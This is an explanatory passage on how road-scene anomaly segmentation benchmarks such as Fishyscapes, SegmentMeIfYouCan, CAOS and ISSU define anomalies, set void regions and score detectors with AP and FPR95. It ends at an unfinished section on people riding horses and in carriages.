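# What counts as an anomaly in road-scene segmentation benchmarks

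## Class lists, anomaly labels and scores

Road anomaly segmentation is the computer vision task of marking the pixels in a street image that show something outside the categories a program learned in training, such as a cow or a lost piece of cargo. It grew out of *semantic segmentation*, which assigns a category to every pixel and which driving systems use to tell road from pavement and cars from people. Segmentation models have no category for much of what can turn up on a road, and since 2016 several research groups have published test sets for measuring how well detectors find such objects. Each group had to decide which pixels in its test set count as anomalies, which count as normal and which to leave out of the score. These decisions affect a method's reported performance.

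### Why every pixel gets a known class

A segmentation model works from a class list, the fixed set of categories it can assign to a pixel. If the list has 19 entries, the neural network computes 19 numbers for each pixel, z₁ to z₁₉. The softmax function then turns them into positive shares that sum to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₉)]

The model assigns each pixel the category with the largest share. The procedure has no "none of these" option, so the model labels a pixel on a cow as *person*, *car*, *vegetation* or some other known class (a category on the class list).

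The winning share is often large even when the object is strange, because the shares only compare the known classes with each other. Suppose an unfamiliar object yields a value of 2 for *person* and −3 for each of the other 18 classes. The share for *person* is then about 0.89, even if real pedestrians usually yield a value of 10. Adding the same constant to all 19 values leaves the shares unchanged, so softmax discards the information that no class fits well. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives a real case in which a leading segmentation model of the time labelled a tiger *person* with high confidence. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) describes this overconfidence as a general tendency of such networks.

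### The Cityscapes labels

The usual class list comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them in Germany. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced it with 5,000 finely annotated images and 20,000 coarsely annotated ones. Anomaly researchers use Cityscapes for training. According to *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024), benchmark designers also typically take its classes as their definition of what is normal.

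The 19 evaluation classes are road and sidewalk; building, wall and fence; pole, traffic light and traffic sign; vegetation and terrain; sky; person and rider; and car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. The annotators also used other labels, and the table below lists every label by the dataset's own categories.

| Category | Evaluation classes | Labels outside the class list |
|---|---|---|
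| Flat | road, sidewalk | parking, rail track |
| Human | person, rider | none |
| Vehicle | car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle | caravan, trailer, license plate |
| Construction | building, wall, fence | guard rail, bridge, tunnel |
| Object | pole, traffic light, traffic sign | pole group |
| Nature | vegetation, terrain | none |
| Sky | sky | none |
| Void | none | ground, dynamic, static |
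| Void (technical) | none | unlabeled, ego vehicle, out of roi, rectification border |

Cityscapes has 30 visual classes, not counting license plates and the technical labels, and 11 of them are not evaluated. The technical labels mark areas such as the visible part of the recording car and a five-pixel strip along the image edge. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* lists the paper's "train" class as "on rails" and counts a license plate as part of the vehicle.

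Cordts and colleagues say they cut the 30 classes to 19 because the others were too rare. Caravans and guard rails, for example, are ordinary sights, and the annotators had names for both, but neither occurred often enough to be included. In any benchmark built on this list, an object outside the 19 classes may therefore be familiar to drivers.

The word *void* needs some care here. In the paper it names one category of labels, which takes in items as unlike each other as luggage and mountains. In practice it also means any pixel left out of the training loss or out of the test score, and in that sense a caravan is void too, though its category is *vehicle*. The label file that Cityscapes distributes makes the mechanism plain. It numbers the 19 classes from 0 to 18, in the order given above, and gives the other labels the training number 255, apart from license plates, which get −1. A typical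 training loss for segmentation is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct class of pixel i)

where the sum runs over the N pixels whose number lies between 0 and 18. Pixels numbered 255 contribute no term. Cordts and colleagues put it in terms of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the network's weights: void pixels induce none.

Cityscapes also excludes void pixels from the test score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions for each class. A model can therefore label a void object, such as a suitcase, as *car* without lowering its score. Good results on the ordinary Cityscapes benchmark do not show how well a model handles unknown objects, and measuring that requires separate test sets.

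### How a detector is tested

An anomaly detector also gives each pixel an anomaly score, which is higher for pixels more likely to be anomalous. The simplest score is one minus the pixel's largest softmax share. The unfamiliar object in the example above would get a score of 0.11, so the detector would probably miss it. More elaborate methods compute the score differently, but the test is the same for all of them.

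Blum and colleagues explain that nobody can specify the correct uncertainty for a pixel, so they use a substitute task whose answer can be checked. They flag every pixel whose score is at or above a threshold and count how often the flagged pixels are anomalies.

The count requires a ground truth, a reference annotation made by people. In the main road benchmarks it has three values:

- *Anomaly*: the detector should flag this pixel.
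- *Not anomaly*: the detector should leave it alone.
- *Void*: the pixel does not count, whatever the detector does there.

Benchmark designers disagree over which objects belong under which value. They also use void to set the region of interest, the part of the image where they score predictions. Chan and colleagues, for instance, mark everything outside the road as void in one of their two test sets, so a false alarm on a house front is not penalized.

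Once the void pixels are out, every remaining pixel falls into one of four groups at a given threshold. Flagged anomaly pixels are true positives (TP) and flagged normal pixels are false positives (FP). Anomaly pixels below the threshold are false negatives (FN), and normal pixels below it are true negatives (TN). Three ratios follow:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous.
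- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomaly pixels that the detector flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal pixels that it flags by mistake.

All three change with the threshold, and benchmarks condense them into two summary figures. *Average precision* (AP), which some papers write as AuPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Lowering the threshold step by step, with P_k and R_k for precision and recall at step k and R₀ = 0, one computes it as

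AP = Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) · P_k

*FPR95* is the false positive rate at the highest threshold where recall is at least 95%. A perfect detector has an AP of 1 and an FPR95 of 0.

This example calculation uses a twelve-pixel image with three anomalous, seven normal and two void pixels. The rows are sorted from highest to lowest anomaly score, and each row gives the ratios for a threshold set at its score.

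| Anomaly score | Ground truth | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | void | – | – | – |
| 0.90 | anomaly | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0/7 |
| 0.80 | anomaly | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0/7 |
| 0.70 | not anomaly | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 0.60 | void | – | – | – |
| 0.50 | not anomaly | 2/4 | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| 0.40 | anomaly | 3/5 | 3/3 | 2/7 |
| 0.30 | not anomaly | 3/6 | 3/3 | 3/7 |
| 0.25 to 0.05 (four pixels) | not anomaly | 3/10 at the end | 3/3 | 7/7 at the end |

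Recall rises only in the three anomaly rows, by a third each time, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.87. Recall first reaches 95% at the score of 0.40. By then the detector has flagged two of the seven normal pixels, so FPR95 is 2/7, or about 0.29. Both figures exclude the void pixels, even though one of them has the highest score in the image. If the annotator had labeled both void pixels *not anomaly*, the same detector would have had an AP of about 0.53 and an FPR95 of 0.44.

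### Why the benchmarks report two figures

Anomalies usually fill a small part of the picture. The relevant quantity is prevalence, the share of anomaly pixels among all scored pixels. Write it as π, recall as R and the false positive rate as F. Then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Based on the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues publish, prevalence is about 14.4% in their anomaly test set, RoadAnomaly21, and about 0.31% in their obstacle test set, RoadObstacle21. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 76% on the first set but under 6% on the second, where roughly 17 of every 18 flagged pixels would be false alarms. Blum and colleagues rejected metrics based on the receiver operating curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, because of this imbalance between anomalous and normal pixels. They rank methods by AP and also include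 FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

AP can get worse from one test set to another while FPR95 improves. Chan and colleagues tested the plain softmax score on both of their sets. On the anomaly set it had an AP of 28.0% and an FPR95 of 72.0%, meaning that to catch 95% of the anomaly pixels it also flagged nearly three quarters of the other pixels. On the obstacle set AP fell to 15.7%, but FPR95 improved to 16.6%. Much of this discrepancy comes from the difference in prevalence, π. A detector that assigns scores at random has a precision near π at every threshold, and so an AP near π. The softmax score's AP was about twice that chance level on the anomaly set and about fifty times it on the obstacle set. AP values from test sets with different prevalence are therefore not directly comparable.

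AP and FPR95 both count pixels, which gives large objects more weight. Anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 cover from 0.5% to 40% of the image, so in images of equal size the largest counts as much as eighty of the smallest. Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions, where a distant object counts as much as a near one. Most comparisons between papers still use the two pixel metrics.

The ground truth contains errors. When Cordts and colleagues had 30 Cityscapes images annotated twice, 96% of the pixels got the same label both times, or 98% excluding pixels that either annotator had marked void. Many such disagreements would disappear in a task with only two scored labels, where it makes no difference whether a strip of ground is *road* or *sidewalk*. But where anomalies make up 0.31% of the scored area, even a small error rate is large by comparison. At least three people reviewed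 each image in the two *SegmentMeIfYouCan* sets.

### The test sets

Eight test sets recur in this literature. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) lists the year and size of seven of them. The eighth, Road Anomaly, comes from *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) and has 60 images. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) left it out of its main experiments as too small.

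| Test set | Year | Annotated images | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | 2,104 | Stereo recordings of small hazards on German roads |
| Road Anomaly | 2019 | 60 | Photographs of unusual objects, many of them animals, in road scenes |
| Fishyscapes Static | 2019 | 1,000 test, 30 validation | Cityscapes images with pasted objects |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 2019 | 275 test, 100 validation | Relabelled frames from Lost and Found |
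| CAOS StreetHazards | 2019 | 1,500 | Simulated streets with inserted objects |
| CAOS BDD-Anomaly | 2019 | 810 | American driving images with three held-out classes |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 2021 | 100 test, 10 validation | Web photographs with anomalies anywhere in the image |
| RoadObstacle21 | 2021 | 327 test, 30 validation | Recordings of objects on the road ahead |

CAOS stands for Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation. A held-out class is a labelled category that the designers removed from training so it could serve as an anomaly at test time.

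These eight collections are not all independent. Every frame in Fishyscapes Lost and Found comes from the original *Lost and Found* (2016). Blum and colleagues added background labels because the first annotators had marked only the objects and, coarsely, the road. Chan and colleagues made RoadAnomaly21 by revising Road Anomaly. They dropped weak images, corrected labels, introduced a void label and added 68 new images. Because the datasets in each pair overlap, good results on both are weaker evidence for a method than good results on two independent datasets.

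The test labels for Lost and Found and BDD-Anomaly are public, but the organisers of Fishyscapes, RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 keep theirs hidden and do the scoring themselves. Blum and colleagues worried that if the anomalies were public, a developer could train a classifier to separate Cityscapes from those particular objects, and its score would be indistinguishable from that of a method able to recognise anything unfamiliar.

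## What the benchmarks mean by an anomaly

Keeping the test labels secret stops developers from tuning a detector to particular objects. It does not settle which objects should carry the label in the first place, and research groups have settled that in four different ways:

- *Undefined*: the object fits none of the definitions on the class list.
- *Unseen*: no object of its kind appears in the training images.
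- *Held out*: the object belongs to a held-out class, as in BDD-Anomaly.
- *Obstacle*: the object is on the drivable road and is not road surface, whatever its class.

An annotator can identify undefined objects using only the written class definitions. Calling an object unseen requires knowing what the training images contain, including the parts that nobody labelled. Held-out classes are already labelled in the source dataset, so they require no new judgement. Whether an object counts as an obstacle depends only on its position.

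An object is not an anomaly under any of these meanings merely because it looks unusual. Chan and colleagues note that some works do use the word that way, but their own definition excludes, for example, a car in a novel colour. In their obstacle set, a patch of road that looks different from the rest is still labelled *not obstacle*. Visual novelty can still affect the results, because a high anomaly score on an oddly coloured car counts as a false alarm.

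Other researchers use the word more broadly. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio et al., 2025) surveys 78 datasets and sorts traffic anomalies by what makes them abnormal: location, semantic category, motion, appearance, an event such as a crash, or the state of the road and the weather. Road anomaly segmentation deals with location and category, which are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree that blocks the road, which they would call an obstacle rather than an anomaly because *vegetation* is a known class and only the tree's position is odd. A lion in the driving lane, by contrast, belongs to a new category.

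### Five objects under the four meanings

Every object in the table below is in a traffic lane. The class list and training images come from Cityscapes, and the held-out classes are motorcycle, train and bicycle, as in BDD-Anomaly.

| Object | Undefined? | Unseen? | Held out? | Obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a new colour | No | No | No | Yes |
| Caravan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cow | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
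| Bicycle lying in the road | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rickshaw | Unclear | Probably | No | Yes |

No two rows are the same. The caravan is undefined because it is not among the 19 evaluation classes. It is not unseen, though, since caravans appear in the training images with their pixels labelled void.

The cow comes closest to what most people would expect an anomaly to be. Blum and colleagues list it among the classes absent from Cityscapes. But it is not an anomaly under the held-out meaning, because it is not one of BDD-Anomaly's three anomaly classes. Designers can hold out only classes that somebody has already labelled, so this kind of test excludes objects too rare to have a label.

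A bicycle on its side is still a bicycle. Its orientation may be new to the model, but that is a difference in appearance, like the colour of the car. The rickshaw is harder to classify. The model has probably not seen one in training, since most Cityscapes recordings come from German cities, but Chan and colleagues call the boundary between cars, vans and rickshaws fuzzy. Borderline vehicles and animals raise enough problems to need separate treatment.

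The "No" for the new-coloured car also assumes that "unseen" refers to *kinds* of object. Taken literally, every individual object in a test image is unseen, since that particular car was never in the training set. The kinds usually come from the class list, so in practice "unseen" depends on the class definitions more than it seems to.

All five objects are obstacles only because of where they are. If the cow walks into a field beside the road, it is no longer an obstacle, but it is still undefined and unseen.

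### Which benchmark uses which meaning

The benchmarks' own descriptions lead to the following assignment. Several combine two meanings.

| Test set | What the designers label as an anomaly | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Hazards on the road, including children and bicycles | Obstacle |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted objects from classes not found in Cityscapes | Unseen |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Hazards from Lost and Found, without children and bicycles | Obstacle and unseen |
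| StreetHazards | 3D models inserted into a driving simulator | Unseen |
| BDD-Anomaly | Motorcycles, trains and bicycles | Held out and unseen |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Regions that annotators cannot clearly assign to a Cityscapes class | Undefined |
| RoadObstacle21 | Objects enclosed by road, all of them also unusual | Obstacle and undefined |

The *SegmentMeIfYouCan* paper defines an anomaly in two ways. In the introduction, Chan and colleagues call an object anomalous if it "strictly cannot be seen in the Cityscapes data". Later, they define anomalies as objects that "do not fit any of the class definitions" in the training data. They add that Fishyscapes and CAOS use the same definition, which is only roughly true.

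Both definitions count the cow as an anomaly. They disagree when an object is outside the class list but appears in the training images, as a caravan does, or when it belongs to a listed class but looks like nothing in those images. A double-decker bus would be an example of the second case if none passed the cameras that recorded Cityscapes, because it fits the definition of *bus*.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with objects like the caravan. They write that void regions in Cityscapes are not strictly anomalies, since they are present during training, and give this as one reason for adding an obstacle track. Their labelling policy for RoadAnomaly21 follows the Cityscapes class definitions. A region that fits a class is *not anomaly*, and a region that annotators cannot clearly assign to any class is *anomaly*. They exclude some regions from the test score as void, including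 ambiguous cases and objects of little interest in a street scene, such as mountains, background water and street lights. On a plain reading of this policy, a caravan is an anomaly.

A good argument for using the class definitions is that any label the model gives a caravan is wrong, whether or not caravans appeared in its training images, and a driving system needs to detect the error in both cases. The argument for requiring anomalies to be unseen in training is that it makes a good score more informative. If caravans appear in the training images as void pixels, a developer can use those pixels as examples of the unknown, as Blum and colleagues did with void pixels for two of their baseline methods. Success on caravans would then be weak evidence that the detector can find objects absent from training, such as cows.

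*Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024), which deals with laser scans instead of photographs, defines the unknown class as everything outside a fixed number of predefined classes. Whether unknown objects may appear during training is then a separate question. The image benchmarks would have been less confusing if they had made the same separation.

Fishyscapes Static leans towards defining an anomaly as something "unseen". Blum and colleagues pasted objects from 12 classes of Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, into Cityscapes images. The classes are aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. Blum and colleagues value the limited variety of Cityscapes scenes because it helps ensure that the backgrounds contain none of these objects. They also exclude background pixels marked void in Cityscapes from the test score, because these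 pixels may be borderline cases.

Because the anomalies are pasted in, their outlines come from the editing process and need no annotator. The objects can appear almost anywhere except on the recording car, though Blum and colleagues made mammals more likely in the lower half of the picture and birds and aeroplanes more likely in the upper half. Many of the anomalies are therefore not obstacles. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, object that the lighting and orientation of pasted objects do not match the scene, so a detector might find signs of editing instead of unfamiliar objects. Blum and colleagues anticipated this problem and included the real images from Lost and Found partly to check for it.

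In the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, the road hazards are the anomalies and the Cityscapes classes are the background. Anything else is void and is left out of the test score. A caravan parked beside the road would therefore not be scored, although it would count as an anomaly under RoadAnomaly21's policy.

StreetHazards, the simulated half of CAOS, only makes sense if "anomaly" means "unseen". Hendrycks and colleagues trained their models on 12 classes, one of which is *vehicle*, and inserted 250 different 3D models into the test scenes. The inserted objects include motorcycles, trains, fire trucks, tractors and trailers. These are all vehicles in the ordinary sense, so an annotator who went by the class definitions would have to label them as normal. Consistent with the unseen meaning, Hendrycks and colleagues left out playground equipment and various trees because the simulator's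 ordinary scenery already contains them.

Another of the 12 classes is *background*, which holds everything that the other 11 do not. On a strict reading, this catch-all class leaves no object undefined. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether such a class could detect anomalies by using its probability as the anomaly score. On StreetHazards it did worse than the plain softmax score, with an AP of 4.5% against 6.6% and an FPR95 of 69.0% against 33.7%. A model that learns *background* from ordinary scenery evidently does not learn to assign unfamiliar objects to it.

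### Children and bicycles in Lost and Found

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Lost and Found contains 35 different objects, and developers may train on many of them. Only nine are new at test time, so an object never had to be new to count as a hazard in this dataset. Huang and colleagues list the dataset under obstacle segmentation and, because of those nine objects, also under anomaly segmentation.

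The hazards in Lost and Found include children and bicycles. Cityscapes has the classes *person* and *bicycle*, so a model trained on it should recognise both. Chan and colleagues consider this inconsistent and point out that children are anomalies in Lost and Found while other people are not.

Two groups removed these cases. For the Fishyscapes version, Blum and colleagues filtered out the sequences in which the hazard is a child or a bike, because both belong to regular Cityscapes data. They also thinned out the repetitive sequences, labelling at least every sixth image, and dropped images that contained no object. Chan and colleagues made a subset that they call LostAndFound-NoKnown, and they give these figures for the test images:

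| Lost and Found test images | Original | NoKnown |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,203 | 1,043 |
| Separate labelled regions | 1,864 | 1,709 |
| Types of object | 9 | 7 |
| Scenes | 13 | 12 |

The filter removed 160 images (13%) and 155 regions (8%). These numbers overstate how many children and bicycles there were, because Chan and colleagues also removed images with invalid annotations in the same step. At least five of the discarded images had no labelled object, since the 160 images contained only 155 regions.

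The original labels are wrong if the dataset is meant to test for unseen or undefined objects, but coherent if it is meant to test for obstacles. In the first case, a detector built on a Cityscapes model would rightly give a child a low anomaly score, because the model already has a class for people, but the benchmark would count this as a miss. In the second, the labels make sense because a car must not hit a child or a bicycle, even though both are on the class list.

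The complaint about other people is also much weaker under this reading, because an adult on the pavement is not an obstacle. An adult walking on the roadway is, however, so if the annotators left such a person unlabelled, that would be an error even by the obstacle standard.

The filtered NoKnown subset suits an anomaly detector that works alongside a segmentation model and only has to catch what falls outside the known classes. The original labels are a better test of a single detector that has to find everything on the road. For that detector, removing the children excludes some of the most important cases.

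RoadObstacle21 avoids the dispute through its choice of objects. Chan and colleagues define the task as finding anything on the road that a car cannot drive over, known or unknown, but they selected obstacles that would also pass as anomalies, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. This keeps the labels consistent under both meanings but makes the data narrower than the definition. None of the 31 obstacle types was meant to be an ordinary road user, so a detector could do well on the dataset and still ignore a person lying in the road.

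### The dispute over BDD-Anomaly

BDD-Anomaly, the photographic half of CAOS, uses already labelled classes as its anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues started from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset with 7,000 training and 1,000 validation images for segmentation. They chose three infrequent classes, motorcycle, train and bicycle, and moved every image that contained one of them into the test set. The resulting split has 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing.

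Removing whole images makes the three classes unseen as well as held out. Designers can also hold a class out by keeping its images in the training set and marking its pixels as void in the training loss. *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (2022) describes both options and uses complete removal so that the objects count as truly unseen. With the void option, the held-out objects would still appear in the training images without a class, as caravans do in Cityscapes.

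Removing every image that contains a class is practical only for rare classes, because the other objects in those images, such as cars and pedestrians, are lost too. For BDD-Anomaly, this removed about a tenth of the training images. Excluding a class such as *person* would remove far more.

An obvious objection to BDD-Anomaly is that all three of its anomaly classes are also Cityscapes classes. A model trained on Cityscapes has learned to recognise bicycles, so it should give a bicycle a low anomaly score. The benchmark would count that score as an error, so models that recognise these classes better would get worse results.

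*Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that illustrate the objection. A model trained with the full class list segments trains, motorcycles and bicycles as ordinary traffic. The overlap between predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area, was 72.3% for trains, 69.3% for motorcycles and 60.9% for bicycles.

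BDD-Anomaly, however, comes with its own training images. For a model trained only on those, the three classes are new and the test is valid. Sodano and colleagues train only on Cityscapes for *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and only on BDD-Anomaly's own training set for BDD-Anomaly. The objection therefore applies only when a model has been trained on other images. Readers can't interpret a result on BDD-Anomaly unless the paper states what the model was trained on.

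Another criticism, from Chan and colleagues, is that the dataset has only three types of anomaly. They also found labelling mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues had already defended the dataset's variety by counting individual objects instead of types, and by that count it has far more than Lost and Found. Both counts are correct, but the number of types seems more relevant here, because testing a detector on many objects of one type reveals little about how it would respond to another type.

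Sodano and colleagues also use a variant, BDDAnomaly*, which they credit to Besnier and colleagues. It holds out only trains and motorcycles, so bicycles are a known class again. Flagging a bicycle as an anomaly is therefore correct on BDDAnomaly but a false alarm on BDDAnomaly*. This is a large change, because bicycles make up about 70% of the objects in the three classes across BDD100K, where Hendrycks and colleagues count 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains.

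Sodano and colleagues used the variant to test whether a model can tell which known class a new object most resembles. For the correct answers, they paired motorcycles with cars and trains with trucks. Unlike a cow or a sofa, every held-out class has an obvious relative among the known classes.

Results on BDD-Anomaly also need care for a reason unrelated to the definition. Sodano and colleagues report an AP of 96.1% and an FPR95 of 6.9% for their method. The best earlier figures in their comparison, which match those of Hendrycks and colleagues, are 5.4% and 14.0%. The new method probably does not explain all of this jump in AP. When Sodano and colleagues removed their two main additions and thresholded the softmax outputs, AP was still 46.9%, while FPR95 rose to 93.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues report 3.7% and 24.5% for their plain softmax score. If both teams had trained and scored their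 models in the same way, two fairly similar baselines should not differ so much, with one far better on AP but far worse on FPR95. One possible cause is that Hendrycks and colleagues computed the metrics for each image separately and then averaged them.

Holding out classes is common outside these two versions. *GOSS* (2022) divides the labelled categories of Cityscapes and of COCO-Stuff, a general photo dataset, into known and unknown ones, so some Cityscapes classes count as anomalies. The split is meant to provide natural images with several unknown classes next to each other, because datasets such as StreetHazards and Road Anomaly mostly show isolated objects.

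### How the anomalies change with the class list

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojir and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISSU, a dataset with labels for both known classes and anomalies. It has 3,436 training, 762 validation and 980 test images from Indian roads, along with 1,140 labelled frames from dashcam clips. Most of the still images come from IDD, an earlier dataset of Indian street scenes with 30 classes of its own.

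Laskar and colleagues adapted the 19 Cityscapes classes. Indian roads often have no clear edge, so their *road* class also includes the drivable ground beside the road. They also removed traffic cones and short poles on the road from the *traffic sign* class and counted them as anomalies, in line with earlier anomaly benchmarks.

An object counts as an anomaly in ISSU if it falls outside the 19 classes and is on the road or within two metres of it. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* adds that the object must be likely to damage a vehicle or make it change course. Common objects do not count even if they meet these conditions. Auto-rickshaws and banners are outside the 19 classes, but Laskar and colleagues marked them as void in both the training and test images because they are so common on Indian roads. The anomalies include tyres, bins, water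 tanks, animals, rope, piles of sand, fruit from roadside stalls and deep potholes.

The rule thus starts from "undefined" and adds conditions about position, danger and rarity. Rarity is new among these benchmarks, and it explains how the rickshaw can be void here while a traffic cone is an anomaly. The effect of the class list is easy to see, because the same photographs carry two sets of labels:

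| Object near the road | With IDD's 30 classes | In ISSU |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | Known class (*animal*) | Anomaly |
| Auto-rickshaw | Known class (*auto-rickshaw*) | Void |
| Traffic cone | Known class (*traffic sign*) | Anomaly |
| Bicycle | Known class (*bicycle*) | Known class (*bicycle*) |

The pictures are the same in both columns. A cow on an Indian road is not surprising, and Laskar and colleagues could have kept *animal* as a twentieth class.

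ISSU uses the term "road obstacle" differently from its predecessors. In its road obstacle test, only road pixels and anomaly pixels count towards the score. A bicycle lying in the road is neither, so it becomes void, although it would be an obstacle under RoadObstacle21's definition. ISSU's obstacle test is therefore a test for undefined objects with most of the scene left out.

The anomalies in ISSU are only loosely "unseen". Laskar and colleagues put the images with anomalies into the test set and trained on the rest. But an object of the same kind was labelled void if it stood more than two metres from the road, and the training images may contain such objects. The detectors also start from networks already trained on other photographs, in several cases on ImageNet-22K, a huge labelled collection. Hendrycks and colleagues mention deer, rhinos and raccoons among its classes. A network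 can therefore have been trained on pictures of an animal that appears in none of the street images.

Laskar and colleagues trained detectors once on ISSU and once on Cityscapes, and tested both versions on the same 980 images. The table shows four of the detectors. RbA, UNO and Mask2Anomaly predict whole regions and were trained with extra outlier images. PixOOD scores each pixel separately and was trained without outlier images. All values are percentages.

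| Detector | Scored area | AP, trained on ISSU | AP, trained on Cityscapes | FPR95, trained on ISSU | FPR95, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Whole scene | 79.1 | 56.4 | 3.9 | 80.7 |
| UNO | Whole scene | 71.4 | 55.5 | 3.0 | 92.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Whole scene | 32.0 | 37.5 | 66.9 | 79.8 |
| PixOOD | Whole scene | 20.3 | 11.4 | 39.4 | 73.7 |
| RbA | Road and anomalies | 95.8 | 76.1 | 1.7 | 68.9 |
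| UNO | Road and anomalies | 94.0 | 66.3 | 1.2 | 90.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Road and anomalies | 48.9 | 63.3 | 78.5 | 45.8 |
| PixOOD | Road and anomalies | 93.1 | 92.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

When trained on Cityscapes, the two best detectors lose 16 to 23 points of AP on the whole scene, and their FPR95 rises from under 4% to over 80%. Laskar and colleagues write that performance drops significantly for all methods, but Mask2Anomaly is an exception in AP, though its results were already weak. PixOOD's results hardly change on the road area alone, which Laskar and colleagues attribute to roads looking much alike in both countries.

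Despite their high FPR95 values, RbA and UNO still found about 79% of the anomaly pixels at a threshold that flags 5% of the normal pixels, compared with 96% and 97% after training on ISSU. The FPR95 values are high because some objects are hard to detect, and reaching 95% recall requires a threshold so low that the detectors also flag most of the street.

Both versions of each detector had the same 19 class names and were tested against the same ground truth, but their training images had made different kinds of street normal. A model trained on Cityscapes raises a false alarm whenever it gives a high anomaly score to Indian shopfronts, crowds or vehicles that belong to known classes but look unlike its training images. Ordinary segmentation accuracy does little to prevent this. For example, UNO's average overlap on the known classes fell only from 73.7% to 68.1%, while its FPR95 rose from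 3.0% to 92.9%.

The altered class definitions could also have contributed, since Cityscapes marks the edge of the road differently, but the dashcam clips suggest that a drop this large can occur without them. The clips also come from Indian roads, and Laskar and colleagues labelled them by the same rules, but a cheaper camera recorded them. UNO trained on ISSU had an FPR95 of 89.7% on the clips, nearly as high as after training on Cityscapes. RbA did better, at 29.4%. The clips may also contain harder anomalies, so the camera may not be the only cause. Still, a change in how the pictures look can apparently hurt a detector's score as much as moving it to another continent, even though such a change is not an anomaly under any of the four meanings.

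## Animals, riders and unusual vehicles

The annotators of RoadAnomaly21 judged objects by the Cityscapes class definitions, so their wording matters most for objects that nearly fit a class. Cordts and colleagues published the definitions in a supplement to the Cityscapes paper, and the Cityscapes annotators followed them when labelling and checking the images. The table summarizes the definitions relevant to disputed objects.

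| Label | What it covers | On the class list? |
|---|---|---|
| person | People who would mainly use their legs to move, including babies and anyone pushing a bicycle | Yes |
| rider | People who rely on a device to move, such as a bicycle, horse, wheelchair, road-cleaning car or convertible | Yes |
| car | Cars, jeeps, SUVs, and vans whose cab and cargo space form one body | Yes |
| truck | Trucks, pickups, vans whose body is separate from the cab, and the trailers of all these | Yes |
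| bus | Buses for nine or more people, in public or long-distance transport | Yes |
| motorcycle | Motorcycles, mopeds and scooters, without the people on them | Yes |
| traffic sign | The front of signs that a public authority put up to inform road users, including warning reflector posts | Yes |
| building | Structures that house or shelter people, including bus stops and car ports | Yes |
| caravan | Vehicles that contain living quarters or appear to, and trailers used for living | No |
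| trailer | Trailers for any vehicle, except those attached to trucks | No |
| dynamic | Movable objects that fit no other class, such as bins, pushchairs, luggage, animals, chairs and tables | No |

Cityscapes annotators also label any background visible through an object as part of that object, which keeps the outlines simple. The driver of a closed car, visible only through a window, is therefore labeled *car*, while the driver of a convertible is labeled *rider*.

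### Animals

Cityscapes has no class for animals. Cordts and colleagues give them as an example of *dynamic*, one of the void labels. A dog on a lead can appear in a training image, but the model learns no category for it because the training loss skips the dog's pixels.

A dog is an anomaly if the word means "undefined", since it fits none of the 19 classes. If the word means "unseen", the answer depends on whether the cameras recorded any dogs, and it can differ between species. An elephant is very unlikely to appear in images of German inner cities, while a dog is likely to and a horse is possible. Cordts and colleagues mention horses in their definition of *rider*, which suggests that they had either seen some or expected to.

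The dataset's published statistics don't show how often animals appear. Cordts and colleagues count pixels by label, and animals share a label with bins, luggage and café chairs. A program therefore cannot pick animals out of the label files, and someone would have to look through the images to count them. The finely annotated training and validation images contain about 24,400 people, or seven per image, so very likely at least one of them has a dog. This is only a guess from the number of people, and it doesn't indicate how many dogs there are.

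The same gap affects Fishyscapes Static, whose pasted dogs, horses and chairs are supposed to be absent from Cityscapes. Cityscapes lists chairs and animals as examples of its *dynamic* label, so a model trained on it may well have seen some of these objects, especially chairs. The scoring is less affected, because Fishyscapes Static counts a pasted chair as an anomaly but treats a real chair outside a café as void and excludes it from the score.

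RoadAnomaly21 treats animals of every species as anomalies, which the class definitions justify. Chan and colleagues also use a stricter wording, "unseen", which would justify this for an elephant, but for a dog only if a search of the images found no dogs.

### People on horses and in carriages

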